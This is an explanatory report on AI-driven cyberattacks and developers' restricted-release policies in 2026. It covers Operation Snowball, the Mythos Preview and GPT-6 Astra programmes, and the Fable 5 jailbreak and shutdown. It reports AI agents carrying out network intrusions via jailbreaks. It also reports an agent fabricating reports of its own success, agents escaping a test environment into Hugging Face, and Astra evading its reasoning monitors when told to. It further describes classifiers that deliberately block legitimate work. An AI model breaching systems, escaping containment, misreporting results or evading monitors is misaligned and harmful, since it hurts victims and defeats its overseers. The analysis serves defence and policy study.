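The amount of data the agent reached is less certain than the headlines suggested. The transcripts show it extracting dozens of sets of login details, private keys and account data from a healthcare organisation's network. The larger claims come from the agent's own reports, which list subscribers' billing records, about 80 backups from a system that monitors the provider's business customers, and a database, still protected only by its default password, with what Malbear described as millions of patient records.

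Claude's fabrications in the GTG-1002 case are a good reason not to trust an agent's account of its own success. The Malbear post does not make clear whether Malbear checked the claims with any victim, how much data left the network or whether the agent breached all 13 organisations. Amar Ujala adds that no third party has verified the campaign's scale. The flaw that let the agent in is real, and on 10 November the US cybersecurity agency CISA added it to its list of flaws that attackers are actively using.

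### Who could have stopped Snowball?

That depends partly on where the model ran, which neither Infosecurity Magazine nor Știrile ProTV establishes. Știrile ProTV describes Pham finding a version of the model inside a suspicious server, which might mean that the attacker ran it there. But the wording is imprecise, and a server can hold an agent's files and transcripts while the model runs somewhere else. The jailbreak is weak evidence of a hosted service, because someone who has the weights can remove the refusals by further training. But prompting is easier than retraining, so an attacker with a private copy might have used a jailbreak anyway.

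If the agent used DeepSeek's own service, DeepSeek could have done everything that Anthropic did in 2025. Two weeks of attacks on the same networks should be easy to spot in an account's history. DeepSeek also publishes the weights of its Flash models, so other companies can sell access to them. If the attacker used one of those companies, that company held the logs and could have closed the account. If the attacker ran the model on their own machines, no provider had an account to close.

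Hosting companies can also lose control of the models they run. *Hackers Quietly Swapped a Hosted DeepSeek Model for 53 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) describes how an intruder replaced the copy of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash hosted by Prime Intellect, an AI infrastructure company, with a modified one that refused almost nothing. Customers were getting the modified copy from 8 to 10 November. The swap began on the day Malbear published its findings, so it can't explain Snowball. When Prime Intellect tested the modified copy on two capability benchmarks, the scores had not changed, so a host that checks only its model's capabilities would miss a change like this.

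Even a quick ban might have hindered Snowball's operator very little, because a banned user of an open-weight model can run the same model elsewhere. A banned Claude user, by contrast, has to deceive Anthropic again or settle for a different model.

The telecommunications provider and its customers could have intervened no matter where the model ran. Cisco's fix had been available since August, and changing a default password takes minutes. The agent also used the two older flaws to get further into the network, so somebody would have had to update or replace the affected software too. Even then, the agent might have found other routes. If the attacker rented the server from a company, that company could also have shut it down once somebody reported it.

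### Do safeguards change which models hackers choose?

Charles Li, chief analyst at the Taiwanese research firm TeamT5, says in The Straits Times' *China's hackers use DeepSeek for attacks, researchers say* that Chinese hackers prefer DeepSeek because it is fairly powerful and has very weak safeguards against hacking. He says they would like to use Western models, but getting past the safeguards takes much more effort. TeamT5 had recorded no incident involving Kimi K3, a more powerful Chinese model, and thinks it is too expensive for hackers to run.

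The safeguards on Western models seem to deter some attackers, but they haven't kept the number of attacks down. TeamT5 found that state-affiliated Chinese groups had more than doubled their attacks since they began handing routine work to AI. The groups may also have grown or changed their priorities over the same period, so AI may not explain the whole increase. Still, this pattern is what we would expect if strict safeguards at one developer moved some misuse to another.

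By contrast, researchers at Cisco Talos, the security research arm of the networking company Cisco, saw hackers of all skill levels using mostly closed models and easily getting past the safeguards, according to Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026). They studied chat logs and coding sessions that the hackers had accidentally exposed. However, the logs included prompt histories from machines running Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini, so the sample would naturally contain many closed models and is weak evidence of how many hackers use open ones.

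Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found from one hacker's records that he had used DeepSeek to run his attacks and had tried Claude Code only for connection tests. Unit 42 thought he was probably comparing tools to find the ones he preferred. None of the agent's autonomous attacks succeeded, but Unit 42 still considered its workflow capable of carrying out attacks from start to finish. Help Net Security's *Chinese hacker used DeepSeek to launch autonomous cyberattacks on vulnerable servers* (2026) reports that he also attacked more than 460 systems by hand and broke into three.

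A case from November 2026 is better evidence that agents can make up for a lack of skill. The security firm SOCRadar followed a French-speaking operator who gave an agent 1,801 orders in ordinary language over nine days. He attacked more than 50 targets, mostly in Belgium, France and Switzerland, and stole an insurer's customer database and the archives of 13 town halls. According to ThreatRoundup's *A Jailbroken AI Agent Did the Hacking for an Attacker Who Couldn’t*, he had trouble finding his own output files. Anthropic had suggested in its GTG-1002 report that less experienced groups could carry out large attacks. This operator did so alone a year later, against targets with known, unrepaired flaws. Acronis' *BOSSAI* describes another campaign, in which one operator used 12 agents against organisations in 11 countries, including Taiwan's emergency services.

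Anthropic (2026) reports that GTG-1002's way of working has since spread to every class of attacker the company investigated. Its investigators can no longer infer who is behind an operation from how sophisticated it looks. Free software now reproduces much of the framework that GTG-1002 had to build, so an attacker who loses access to one model may be able to switch to another without rebuilding the framework.

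Nobody knows how common these attacks are. Anthropic can count only the misuse it detects on its own service. Snowball, the SOCRadar case, the Unit 42 case and the Talos logs were all discovered because somebody, or in one case the agent, left files exposed on the internet. A careful attacker with a private copy of a model would be missed in both ways, so the known attackers may be less competent than the rest.

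### The American breaches of November 2026

Several US government systems suffered breaches or outages in November 2026. Intruders disrupted an unclassified network that the CIA and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence use to analyse public information. The FBI began investigating a hack of its National Crime Information Center, and hackers got into the Department of Agriculture's system for paying farmers. The Treasury's financial crimes unit took some systems offline after unauthorised access. In Colorado, an attack on a state app with 2.1 million users probably exposed data on nearly 150,000 people. Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026) lists these cases and reports no sign yet that they were coordinated.

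The evidence for AI's involvement covers only two intrusions. Sources who spoke to the news site Nextgov believe that attackers used ARTEX, an AI-driven attack framework the FBI had warned about earlier that month, against the intelligence network and in a separate, low-impact intrusion into the Defense Department's Cyber Defense Command. No official has publicly said who was responsible for the intelligence breach, though people familiar with the investigation said early signs pointed to China. Hackaday does not identify the model behind ARTEX in either intrusion. Until investigators identify it, there is no way to tell whether the attackers got past a developer's safeguards or used a model that had none.

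## Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-6 Astra (2026): keeping the strongest capabilities for selected users

The hackers described above used models that were on general sale or free to download. On 7 April 2026, Anthropic declined to sell its strongest model, Claude Mythos Preview, to the public. It gave the model only to organisations that would use it to find and fix software flaws. In September, OpenAI was less restrictive with GPT-6 Astra, selling the model widely but limiting its most advanced hacking capabilities to users it had vetted.

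### Project Glasswing

Mythos Preview is a general-purpose model whose hacking skill came from its programming skill, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). The company says that in a few weeks it used the model to find thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities, which are flaws unknown to the software's developers. They included some in every major operating system and web browser. The model found nearly all of them without human guidance and worked out how to exploit many.

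Anthropic held Claude Mythos Preview back because its safeguards could not yet detect and block the most dangerous outputs well enough. It planned to try new safeguards on a less capable Claude Opus model first. It also expected the same abilities to spread soon, possibly to people less committed to safety, and wanted defenders to use the time before then to prepare. The company still published a 244-page model card, which describes the model's abilities and risks. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* points out that this was Anthropic's first model card for a model it was not selling.

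Anthropic called the programme Project Glasswing and launched it with eleven partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. They could search their own systems and open-source software for flaws, and run test attacks. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free usage, after which participants would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. It also gave $4 million to open-source security organisations. Partners were to share what they learned with each other as far as they could.

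In June Anthropic added 150 organisations, including power, water, healthcare and communications companies. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that NATO and ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, also received access.

### More flaws than anyone could fix

Anthropic described three of the early finds in detail. One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker remotely crash any machine running it. Another had been in the video software FFmpeg for 16 years, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without catching it. The model also combined several flaws in the core of Linux to gain complete control of a machine from an ordinary user's account. The programs' maintainers have fixed all of these flaws,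 which makes them better evidence of the model's ability than a benchmark score.

Anthropic said that by June its partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity (Tolomia, 2026, *Anthropic is expanding its restricted cybersecurity AI program to roughly 200 partners*). Many of these may still have been unpatched. CyberScoop described a bottleneck in patching and cited three security organisations that expected attackers with AI to find and exploit flaws faster than defenders could patch them. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, did keep up, finding and patching 271 flaws in one release with the help of Mythos, according to Claw Times, which relays a report by Engadget.

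In November a newer OpenAI model found 81 more flaws in Firefox that Mozilla rated as high severity, according to Riley (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber, an Astra model*. Some may have entered the code since the spring. Still, a head start with one model lets defenders fix the flaws that model can find, and the next model may find more.

### The British tests

The UK government's AI Security Institute tested Mythos Preview in April. In one test, the model had to carry out a 32-step attack on a simulated company network called The Last Ones, from first exploring the network to taking it over completely. The institute estimates that a person would need 20 hours to do this. Its report, *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, says that Mythos Preview finished the attack in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. No model had finished it before, and the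 next best, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps.

In May the institute tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts. It also finished a second simulated network, which no earlier model had finished, in 3 of 10 attempts (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). In the institute's May results, GPT-5.5, released by OpenAI on 23 April, finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts. OpenAI reports 2 of 10 for GPT-5.5 and 7 of 10 for its later GPT-5.6 Sol.

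Ten attempts are too few to rank models that score this close together. A model with a 45% success rate would finish three or fewer of ten attempts about 27% of the time, and six or more about 26% of the time. GPT-5.5 was clearly in the same range as the April version of Mythos Preview. The newer version was probably ahead of both, mainly because it also finished the second network.

The simulated networks were easier to attack than many real ones. Nobody was defending them, they lacked common security software, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. The institute concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks once someone had given it access, but could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones. But the test may understate what a rich attacker could do, because the model's performance was still improving at the institute's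 limit of 100 million tokens per attempt.

### How much time restraint bought

By this one test, Anthropic's restraint kept a model of this strength off the general market for 16 days, from the announcement of Mythos Preview to the release of GPT-5.5. OpenAI cannot have built GPT-5.5 in response, because it was a newly trained base model, which takes far longer to train. The two developers were reaching the same level at about the same time, so neither could have kept models this strong off the market for long by holding back alone.

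Defenders had somewhat more than 16 days, since many of Anthropic's partners had been using the model for several weeks before the announcement. Misusers may also have waited longer, because GPT-5.5 had its own safeguards. OpenAI rated it "High" in security and gave it stricter classifiers, and nearly 200 trusted partners tested it before release, according to the software company Lushbinary's *GPT-5.5 Safety & Security*. OpenAI also delayed access through its API, which lets other software use the model, because API access needed different safeguards. Security workers who proved their identity could get fuller access through a programme that OpenAI had started in February and expanded in April, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*.

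Anthropic's restrictions on Mythos Preview delayed misusers' access to comparable capabilities by 16 days if GPT-5.5's safeguards failed on the first day. If the safeguards held, the delay lasted until someone released a comparable model with weaker safeguards or published the weights of one. The network test also measures only the ability to take over a weak network. Anthropic was also worried about models finding unknown flaws in well-tested software, and GPT-5.5 may have been further behind Mythos Preview at that task.

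Even by a generous estimate, the time was short compared with how long many organisations take to install a fix. In Operation Snowball, the attackers targeted the telecommunications provider through a flaw that Cisco had already fixed. Anthropic treated the restriction as temporary, and in June it released a public model from the same line, Claude Fable 5.

### GPT-6 Astra: from warning to launch in 27 days

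On 7 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra, then in development, had reached the "Critical" level in cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) gives two ways for a model to qualify. The first is to find unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened (specially protected) real-world critical systems and build working exploits for them without human help. The second is to plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from start to finish, given only a general goal.

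In July, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Astra was not involved, but OpenAI paused some training for two weeks to strengthen its controls. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cited both the incident and Astra's possible rating as reasons for stronger safeguards during training. A spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that the pause and extra safety work had delayed Astra's release by some weeks.

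On 1 September OpenAI confirmed the "Critical" rating. Its *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra scored 100% on a benchmark in which models write exploits for known flaws. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen the answers in training, so it built a new test from 20 serious flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, all disclosed between June and August. During that test Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In expert-led assessments, it also built a complete attack that ran commands on a computer when the browser opened a file.

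OpenAI both wrote the definition of "Critical" and decided whether Astra met it. A company has reason to avoid a rating that brings delay and expense, which makes the admission more believable. But the rating also makes the product look very capable, so OpenAI had incentives in both directions.

OpenAI launched Astra two days later. It had trained the model to refuse more reliably, and on the company's own jailbreak tests Astra refused 91.5% of requests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Refusals alone would still be a weak barrier against an attacker who can keep trying, so the classifiers and account monitoring behind them matter a great deal. OpenAI also trained Astra to refuse a wider range of requests from accounts it considers high-risk, which avoids imposing the same limits on everyone.

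Other monitors read Astra's written reasoning and stop actions that look unauthorised. They guard more against harm the model does on its own, as in the Hugging Face incident, than against misuse by customers. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra controls its written reasoning better than GPT-5.6 Sol does and could sometimes evade these monitors when testers told it to.

### One model with two sets of safeguards

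The public and vetted users get the same Astra, but with different safeguards. Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* reports that at launch the public version helped with defensive tasks, such as checking code for security, but blocked the creation of exploits. Anyone who gets past the public safeguards might therefore reach abilities that OpenAI meant for vetted users. Mythos Preview had no public version to jailbreak, so Anthropic's approach was safer against misuse, but it kept the model from people who wanted it for ordinary work.

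OpenAI's approach inconveniences the public too. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that the safeguards could mistakenly interrupt legitimate work, including long tasks unrelated to security. OpenAI said it expected more of these interruptions at launch than it ultimately wanted.

Access restrictions became stricter as the capability became cheaper. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in September, then in November released GPT-6.2 Astra and a lighter model for everyday use, GPT-6.2 Sol. It rated both "Critical". On recent flaws in V8 and Chrome, GPT-6.2 Sol ran its own code in 50.5% of attempts, compared with 31.5% for GPT-6 Astra, according to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026). Within eleven weeks, OpenAI's everyday model had overtaken the first model to receive that rating. GPT-6.2 Sol costs less than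 a tenth as much per token as Anthropic charged for Mythos Preview.

OpenAI responded by blocking more high-risk requests by default. It acknowledged that this would stop some legitimate research and that the new models were less useful than GPT-6 Astra even for permitted security tasks. In early tests, the new models also resisted jailbreaks less well than GPT-6 Astra, and OpenAI adjusted the refusal settings before launch.

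### How users are vetted

OpenAI's access programme, Daybreak, has two tiers. Daybreak Blue is for defensive work such as analysing malicious software, responding to break-ins and checking that a fix works. Daybreak Red is for organisations that carry out authorised attacks to test security. At the end of November 2026, OpenAI applied these rules:

| Model | No approval | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
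|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Astra | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards, unless the organisation also has Red | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-5.6 Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals, after separate approval |

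OpenAI said in September that Daybreak Blue would open Astra's advanced security work to more defenders. Nearly three months later, most Blue users still faced the standard safeguards on Astra. Riley reported in early November that OpenAI was extending early access through Blue to more organisations and individual researchers, so some Blue users may have had more access than the general rules allowed.

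Organisations that apply may have to describe their security work and how they plan to use the model. OpenAI also considers how much an applicant could strengthen security for others. Individuals can apply only for Blue and must prove their identity. Since September they have also had to protect their accounts with hardware security keys, as eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Launches GPT-5.6-Cyber for Advanced Defensive Security Testing* reports. These physical devices make a stolen password much harder to use. Approved users must turn on the looser safeguards for each request or project and may not resell or share their access.

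GPT-6 Cyber, a version of Astra trained for security research, has further restrictions. API requests must normally come from a network OpenAI has approved. OpenAI also trained the model to attack only the targets a researcher has authorised. In a test that placed easy but forbidden targets alongside a hard task, the model exceeded its authorised scope in 0.07% of runs, compared with 5.51% for GPT-5.6 Cyber. This training helps keep the model within its instructions, but it does not verify that the user has permission to attack the targets. OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access* states that vetting is "not expected to prevent all potential misuse".

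Anthropic moved in the same direction on 6 October, when it replaced the single level of access in its own vetting programme, the *Cyber Verification Program*, with three tiers. The programme is open to customers on paid plans, and approved users face fewer classifiers that block requests. Members of Project Glasswing moved to the Specialized Access tier. Google also gave Gemini 4 Argon to vetted defenders first.

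### Arguments over withholding

The argument for withholding a model is that it gives defenders time to fix flaws before attackers can use the model to find them. An attacker needs only one flaw and can use it the day he finds it. A defender has to find the same flaw, write and test a fix, distribute it and wait for people to install it. If both get the model on the same day, the attacker has an advantage until the fix is installed. Fixes made during a head start also protect people who never had access to the model. A developer can widen access later, as Anthropic did, but it cannot undo an attack that early access made possible.

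Sceptics think Anthropic overstated the danger. In *Mythos or mirage*, written for Airbus's security business, Jowers (2026) argues that enthusiasm for machine learning in security has usually given way to a more sober view, and warns of the operational burdens such a model brings. Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos’s offensive capabilities and limits* concludes from the British tests that Mythos Preview could not reliably attack hardened networks on its own. UC Today's *Is Claude Mythos All It’s Hyped Up to Be?* reports that the model did about as well as GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 on isolated tasks at the institute's "apprentice" level. In OpenAI's tests, even GPT-6.2 Astra solved none of the 15 hardest challenges, which involved fully protected targets.

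These results give good reason to doubt that any of the models could break into every target. But most targets are not fully protected. The French-speaking operator in the SOCRadar case used known flaws to rob 13 town halls, and the flaws that Mythos Preview found in OpenBSD and Linux were real enough that the maintainers fixed them.

Another version of the objection is that Mythos Preview was on trend. In November 2025 the UK institute estimated that AI cyber capabilities were doubling every eight months, and in February 2026 it shortened that to 4.7 months. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model* reports that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded even the faster trend, though the institute could not tell whether this was a new trend or a single jump. Being on trend would not have made general release safe. But a steep trend does weaken the case for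 withholding, because it means that rivals will soon catch up, as GPT-5.5 did.

Another complaint is that restricted release favours large firms. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reports that organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview. A company with access can secure its products before competitors do, while a small security firm may lose clients to a rival with a better model. In August, Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that many defenders were also getting frequent refusals from the leading models they could use. By November, some researchers were complaining that Daybreak Blue's limits left them worse equipped than attackers who run open-weight models with the refusals removed, according to TechCrunch, as relayed by The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to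 Daybreak Red customers*.

The developers can answer that large firms make much of the software everyone else runs, so a fix at Microsoft or Apple protects small businesses too. They have also tried to spread the benefits. Anthropic set up a $35 million fund of usage credits for open-source developers, according to ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Expands Access to Mythos 5 AI Model to Strengthen Cyber Defense* (2026). OpenAI lets approved partners build its security models into products and services they sell. Such help is valuable because searching for flaws at scale is expensive. One OpenAI bug hunt cost $1.2 million, according to TechCrunch, and produced patches for 948 potential problems in Linux.

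This approach works well for widely used software, but less well for an organisation's own code and settings. A fix from Microsoft doesn't protect a hospital database that still has its default password, and the hospital is unlikely to be among the first to get vetted access. The approach also leaves two companies with a commercial interest in the choice to decide who gets an advantage. Anthropic suggested in April that an independent body might eventually be better placed to do this kind of work.

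### Unauthorised access and stolen weights

A small group of outsiders gained access to Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced it, according to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model*. One member worked for an Anthropic contractor, according to Bloomberg reporting cited by Fortune (2026). The group reportedly kept using the model, though not for cyberattacks, and still had access when Bloomberg published its story about two weeks later.

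*Unauthorized Group Gains Access to Anthropic’s Mythos AI* (Jungco, 2026) reports that Anthropic confirmed it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through a vendor's systems, and said it had found no evidence of any effect on its core systems. These statements do not confirm that the access occurred, and Anthropic does not appear to have published the outcome of its investigation. If the reports are right, the group did not need a jailbreak to reach one of the most restricted models in the industry. Each organisation that joins a restricted-access programme brings its own employees and contractors, so widening access also creates more routes for unauthorised users to get in.

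The group reportedly used a model running on computers that Anthropic or its vendors controlled, so Anthropic could still cut off the group's access. Anthropic could not cut off someone who had stolen the weights. That person would also escape the vetting and every other safeguard that depends on the developer running the model.

A model's weights can be stolen as soon as they exist, even if the developer keeps the model off the market. Restricting access may also make theft more attractive. A spy agency can try to get a publicly available model by posing as a customer, but it has fewer ways to get one that the developer offers to only 50 organisations.

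The security a model needs depends on who might attack it. Anthropic aimed its ASL-3 standard at non-state attackers, but states have the most to gain from a model that can find unknown flaws in every major operating system. Anthropic had already caught one group, GTG-1002, using a much weaker Claude model, and it believes a state sponsored that group.

For Astra, OpenAI added isolated test environments, tightened limits on network access, and encrypted its checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training). A thief who copies an encrypted file cannot use it without the key. Encryption protects less against an intruder inside the system that runs the model, because that system must decrypt the weights to use them. OpenAI does not specify in its announcements which attackers these measures should stop, so they are hard to compare with Anthropic's standard.

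There seems to be no publicly confirmed theft of either model's weights. But a state that had stolen them would have strong reason to hide it, so defenders could keep planning around an adaptation buffer that had already ended.

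## Claude Fable 5 (June 2026): launch, withdrawal and return

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic began selling Claude Fable 5, a public version of its restricted Mythos model. Axios pointed out in *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) that less than three months earlier, the company had thought no existing safeguards were sufficient for such a model. The US government forced Fable 5 off the market three days after the launch, and it returned on 1 July with a stricter safety classifier.

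### One model sold as two products

Anthropic launched Fable 5 together with Claude Mythos 5, which is the same underlying model. Anyone could buy Fable 5, but only members of Project Glasswing got Mythos 5, which had its safeguards against hacking lifted. Both cost $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, 40% of the price of Mythos Preview.

The main safeguard against public use of the model's hacking skills was a new set of classifiers. When they detect a request about computer security, biology, chemistry or distillation, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead, and the user is told. Anthropic said this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. Anthropic rerouted most biology and chemistry requests because it was no longer certain that blocking a narrow list of weapons topics was enough.

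Anthropic also began keeping all traffic on these models for 30 days, including business customers' traffic, to look for attacks spread over many requests. It admitted that the change hurt its relations with customers.

Before the launch, outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours in a bounty programme without finding a universal jailbreak. The UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a short testing period. Anthropic said that it was probably impossible to rule out universal jailbreaks completely, and that it aimed to make them slow and expensive enough to catch in time.

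### From a phone call to an export order

Amazon is one of Anthropic's largest investors, having put in at least $13 billion. Amazon researchers were testing Fable 5 that week and found a way to get information about cyberattacks that the safeguards should have blocked. Herrera and Nolan (2026), in *The week that changed AI*, report that Amazon promptly told Anthropic. On Thursday 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials during a call about something else, and they encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. According to two people familiar with Amazon, Jassy also told Bessent that he was worried about the hacking abilities of all the leading models, not only Anthropic's.

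In its public statement, Amazon did not confirm any of this, saying only that governments often ask it about security risks and that it does not share the details. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) reports that, according to one of Politico's sources, the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model, so it is unclear whether Amazon ran the tests on its own initiative. *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (Axios, 2026) reports that at least five other companies also called senior officials on Thursday evening and Friday morning.

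The two sides disagree about what happened next. An official told Axios that the administration had spent hours early on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down and did not explain the threat. At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick that barred it from giving Fable 5 or Mythos 5 to any foreign national without government approval.

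The ban also covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, because American export rules treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner as an export wherever that person is. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so by about 10 p.m. it had cut off everyone. President Trump had approved the ban, according to Wall Street Journal reporting cited in the Washington Examiner's *Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses*. The government had never before used export controls to halt a commercial AI model already in wide public use.

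### The government's reading

David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, gave the administration's version on X. He wrote that a trusted partner of both sides had found a jailbreak, and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused officials' request to fix it or withdraw the model. Sacks said the administration then issued the order reluctantly and hoped Fable 5 could return soon. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that Anthropic had been overconfident, and that nothing would have happened if the company had fixed the problem or paused access.

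Officials had reasons for concern besides Amazon's report, including Anthropic's own warnings in April. They were also unhappy about who had access to Mythos. According to Washington Post reporting cited by Herrera and Nolan, Anthropic added about 50 organisations to a list of 111 that the government had approved, one of them a South Korean telecommunications firm that officials suspected of links to China. A source close to Anthropic said the company quickly cut off a telecommunications company when the government asked. The National Security Agency was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out.

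Ten days after the order, the "Five Eyes" intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand warned that frontier models would transform cyberattacks within months. Satter (2026), in *‘Five Eyes’ intelligence alliance warns that new AI models pose urgent cyber*, describes the warning as light on details, but it shows that officials other than those quarrelling with Anthropic were also worried.

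Semafor reported, citing unnamed sources, that the government suspected a Chinese-linked group had already used the bypass. This claim is more alarming but has much less support. Nolan notes that Semafor could not establish what evidence the government had, and Anthropic said officials had never raised Chinese access in their talks.

Explaining the choice of target, an administration official told Axios that other companies' models posed no comparable threat because they did not reach the level of Mythos, and that any future model at that level would have to go through the government. This rule is consistent, but it makes the underlying model's abilities decisive and gives little weight to the safeguards around it. Critics suspected a political motive. Earlier in 2026, the administration had labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the company refused to let the Pentagon use its models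 for every lawful purpose. Sacks denied any connection.

### Anthropic's reading

On the evening of the order, Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described the bypass as narrow. The company said it had seen the bypass expose a few minor, already known flaws that other public models could find without one. It agreed that governments should be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent legal process based on technical facts. It argued that no leading developer could release anything if every narrow jailbreak led to a recall.

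Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), published on 30 June, reported that Amazon's researchers had got the model to identify a number of software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic found that less capable models, including Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws. All eight models it tried, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic concluded that the bypass had exposed only routine defensive work.

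Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, read Amazon's report and largely agreed. She told Axios that the researchers had asked questions that defenders normally ask, and that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the findings. Anthropic had given her the report, so she was not a randomly chosen reviewer, but she is one of the few people outside the dispute who have read it and spoken publicly.

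Other people also reported jailbreaks of Fable 5 in June. Anthropic judged all of them minor, but these were separate claims and don't show whether Amazon's was serious. Anthropic understood that the government had received a report of one potential jailbreak, and believed that Amazon's report was the basis of the order.

The comparison with weaker models is the best evidence in the dispute, and it favours Anthropic. If an attacker could get the same help from Kimi K2.7, which an American order to Anthropic does not restrict, then withdrawing Fable 5 did not keep that help from anyone. But Anthropic did not explain how it ran the comparison, and a weaker model finds a flaw much more easily if the tester already knows where to point it.

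The comparison also covers only the flaws in Amazon's report. Someone who made the same kind of request about better-protected software might have found a flaw that no weaker model could find. Anthropic says the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos-class models, which is true of the examples it describes but harder to prove for software on which nobody tried the technique. This is probably the strongest argument for the government's caution, although officials do not seem to have made it publicly.

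"Routine defensive work" also describes the exploit code too favorably. In July Anthropic published the categories its classifiers use, and exploit development is in a high-risk group that Fable 5 is supposed to block. By Anthropic's definitions, the safeguard failed to block the exploit code, even if the result was harmless.

### How the model came back

Anthropic's engineers reached Washington by Sunday 14 June, and by Tuesday the talks had stalled. According to press accounts, officials wanted safeguards that nobody could bypass, which many experts consider impossible for any current model. Charlie Bullock of the research organisation LawAI told Herrera and Nolan that the order was on "very shaky legal ground", because it relied on powers never designed for models that people only use over the internet. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law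 firm Greenberg Traurig called the order an escalation in the use of export controls and advised AI companies to consider how they would check their users' nationality.

On 26 June the government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 went back on sale the next day, after almost three weeks offline. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in Amazon's report in over 99% of cases. The company says the remaining cases may yield information too vague to help an attacker. It also says the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

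Blocked requests now go to Opus 4.8, which had found the same flaws and written the same exploit demonstration in Anthropic's tests. Someone who repeats Amazon's requests may therefore get much the same answers as before, unless Opus 4.8's own safeguards block them. The fix did little for security if Anthropic was right that the bypass was harmless, and it is an odd remedy if the bypass was dangerous.

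Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, quick warnings about serious jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research. These promises could do more for security than the classifier, since officials could test the next model before its release. The company had told the government about the planned launch of Fable 5 several times, according to one of its sources, and the government had not objected.

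The order's side effects are harder to measure. The defenders in Project Glasswing lost access to Mythos 5 for at least two weeks, though the order did not cover Anthropic's other models. British hospitals lost access to Fable 5, according to the MP Al Carns, and several European politicians called for AI that another country could not switch off. Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, warned that developers might become less open with the government. Amazon's report of a bypass to Anthropic and the government led to the shutdown, so the next company to find one may hesitate to tell the government.

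### The safety margin

A classifier has to classify every request, including many whose purpose is unclear. Anthropic therefore deliberately blocks some requests that are probably harmless, and it calls these the safety margin. It made the margin much wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. Anthropic sorts requests about computer security into four groups.

| Group | Examples | What Fable 5's classifiers should do |
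|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block everything |
| High-risk dual use | Authorised break-in tests, writing exploits, finding flaws that other available models would miss | Block, until Anthropic can better control who has access |
| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other tools can already find, research on public systems | Allow many, but block a large share as the safety margin |
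| Benign | Debugging, installing fixes, analysing logs | Allow, though some mistaken blocks will occur |

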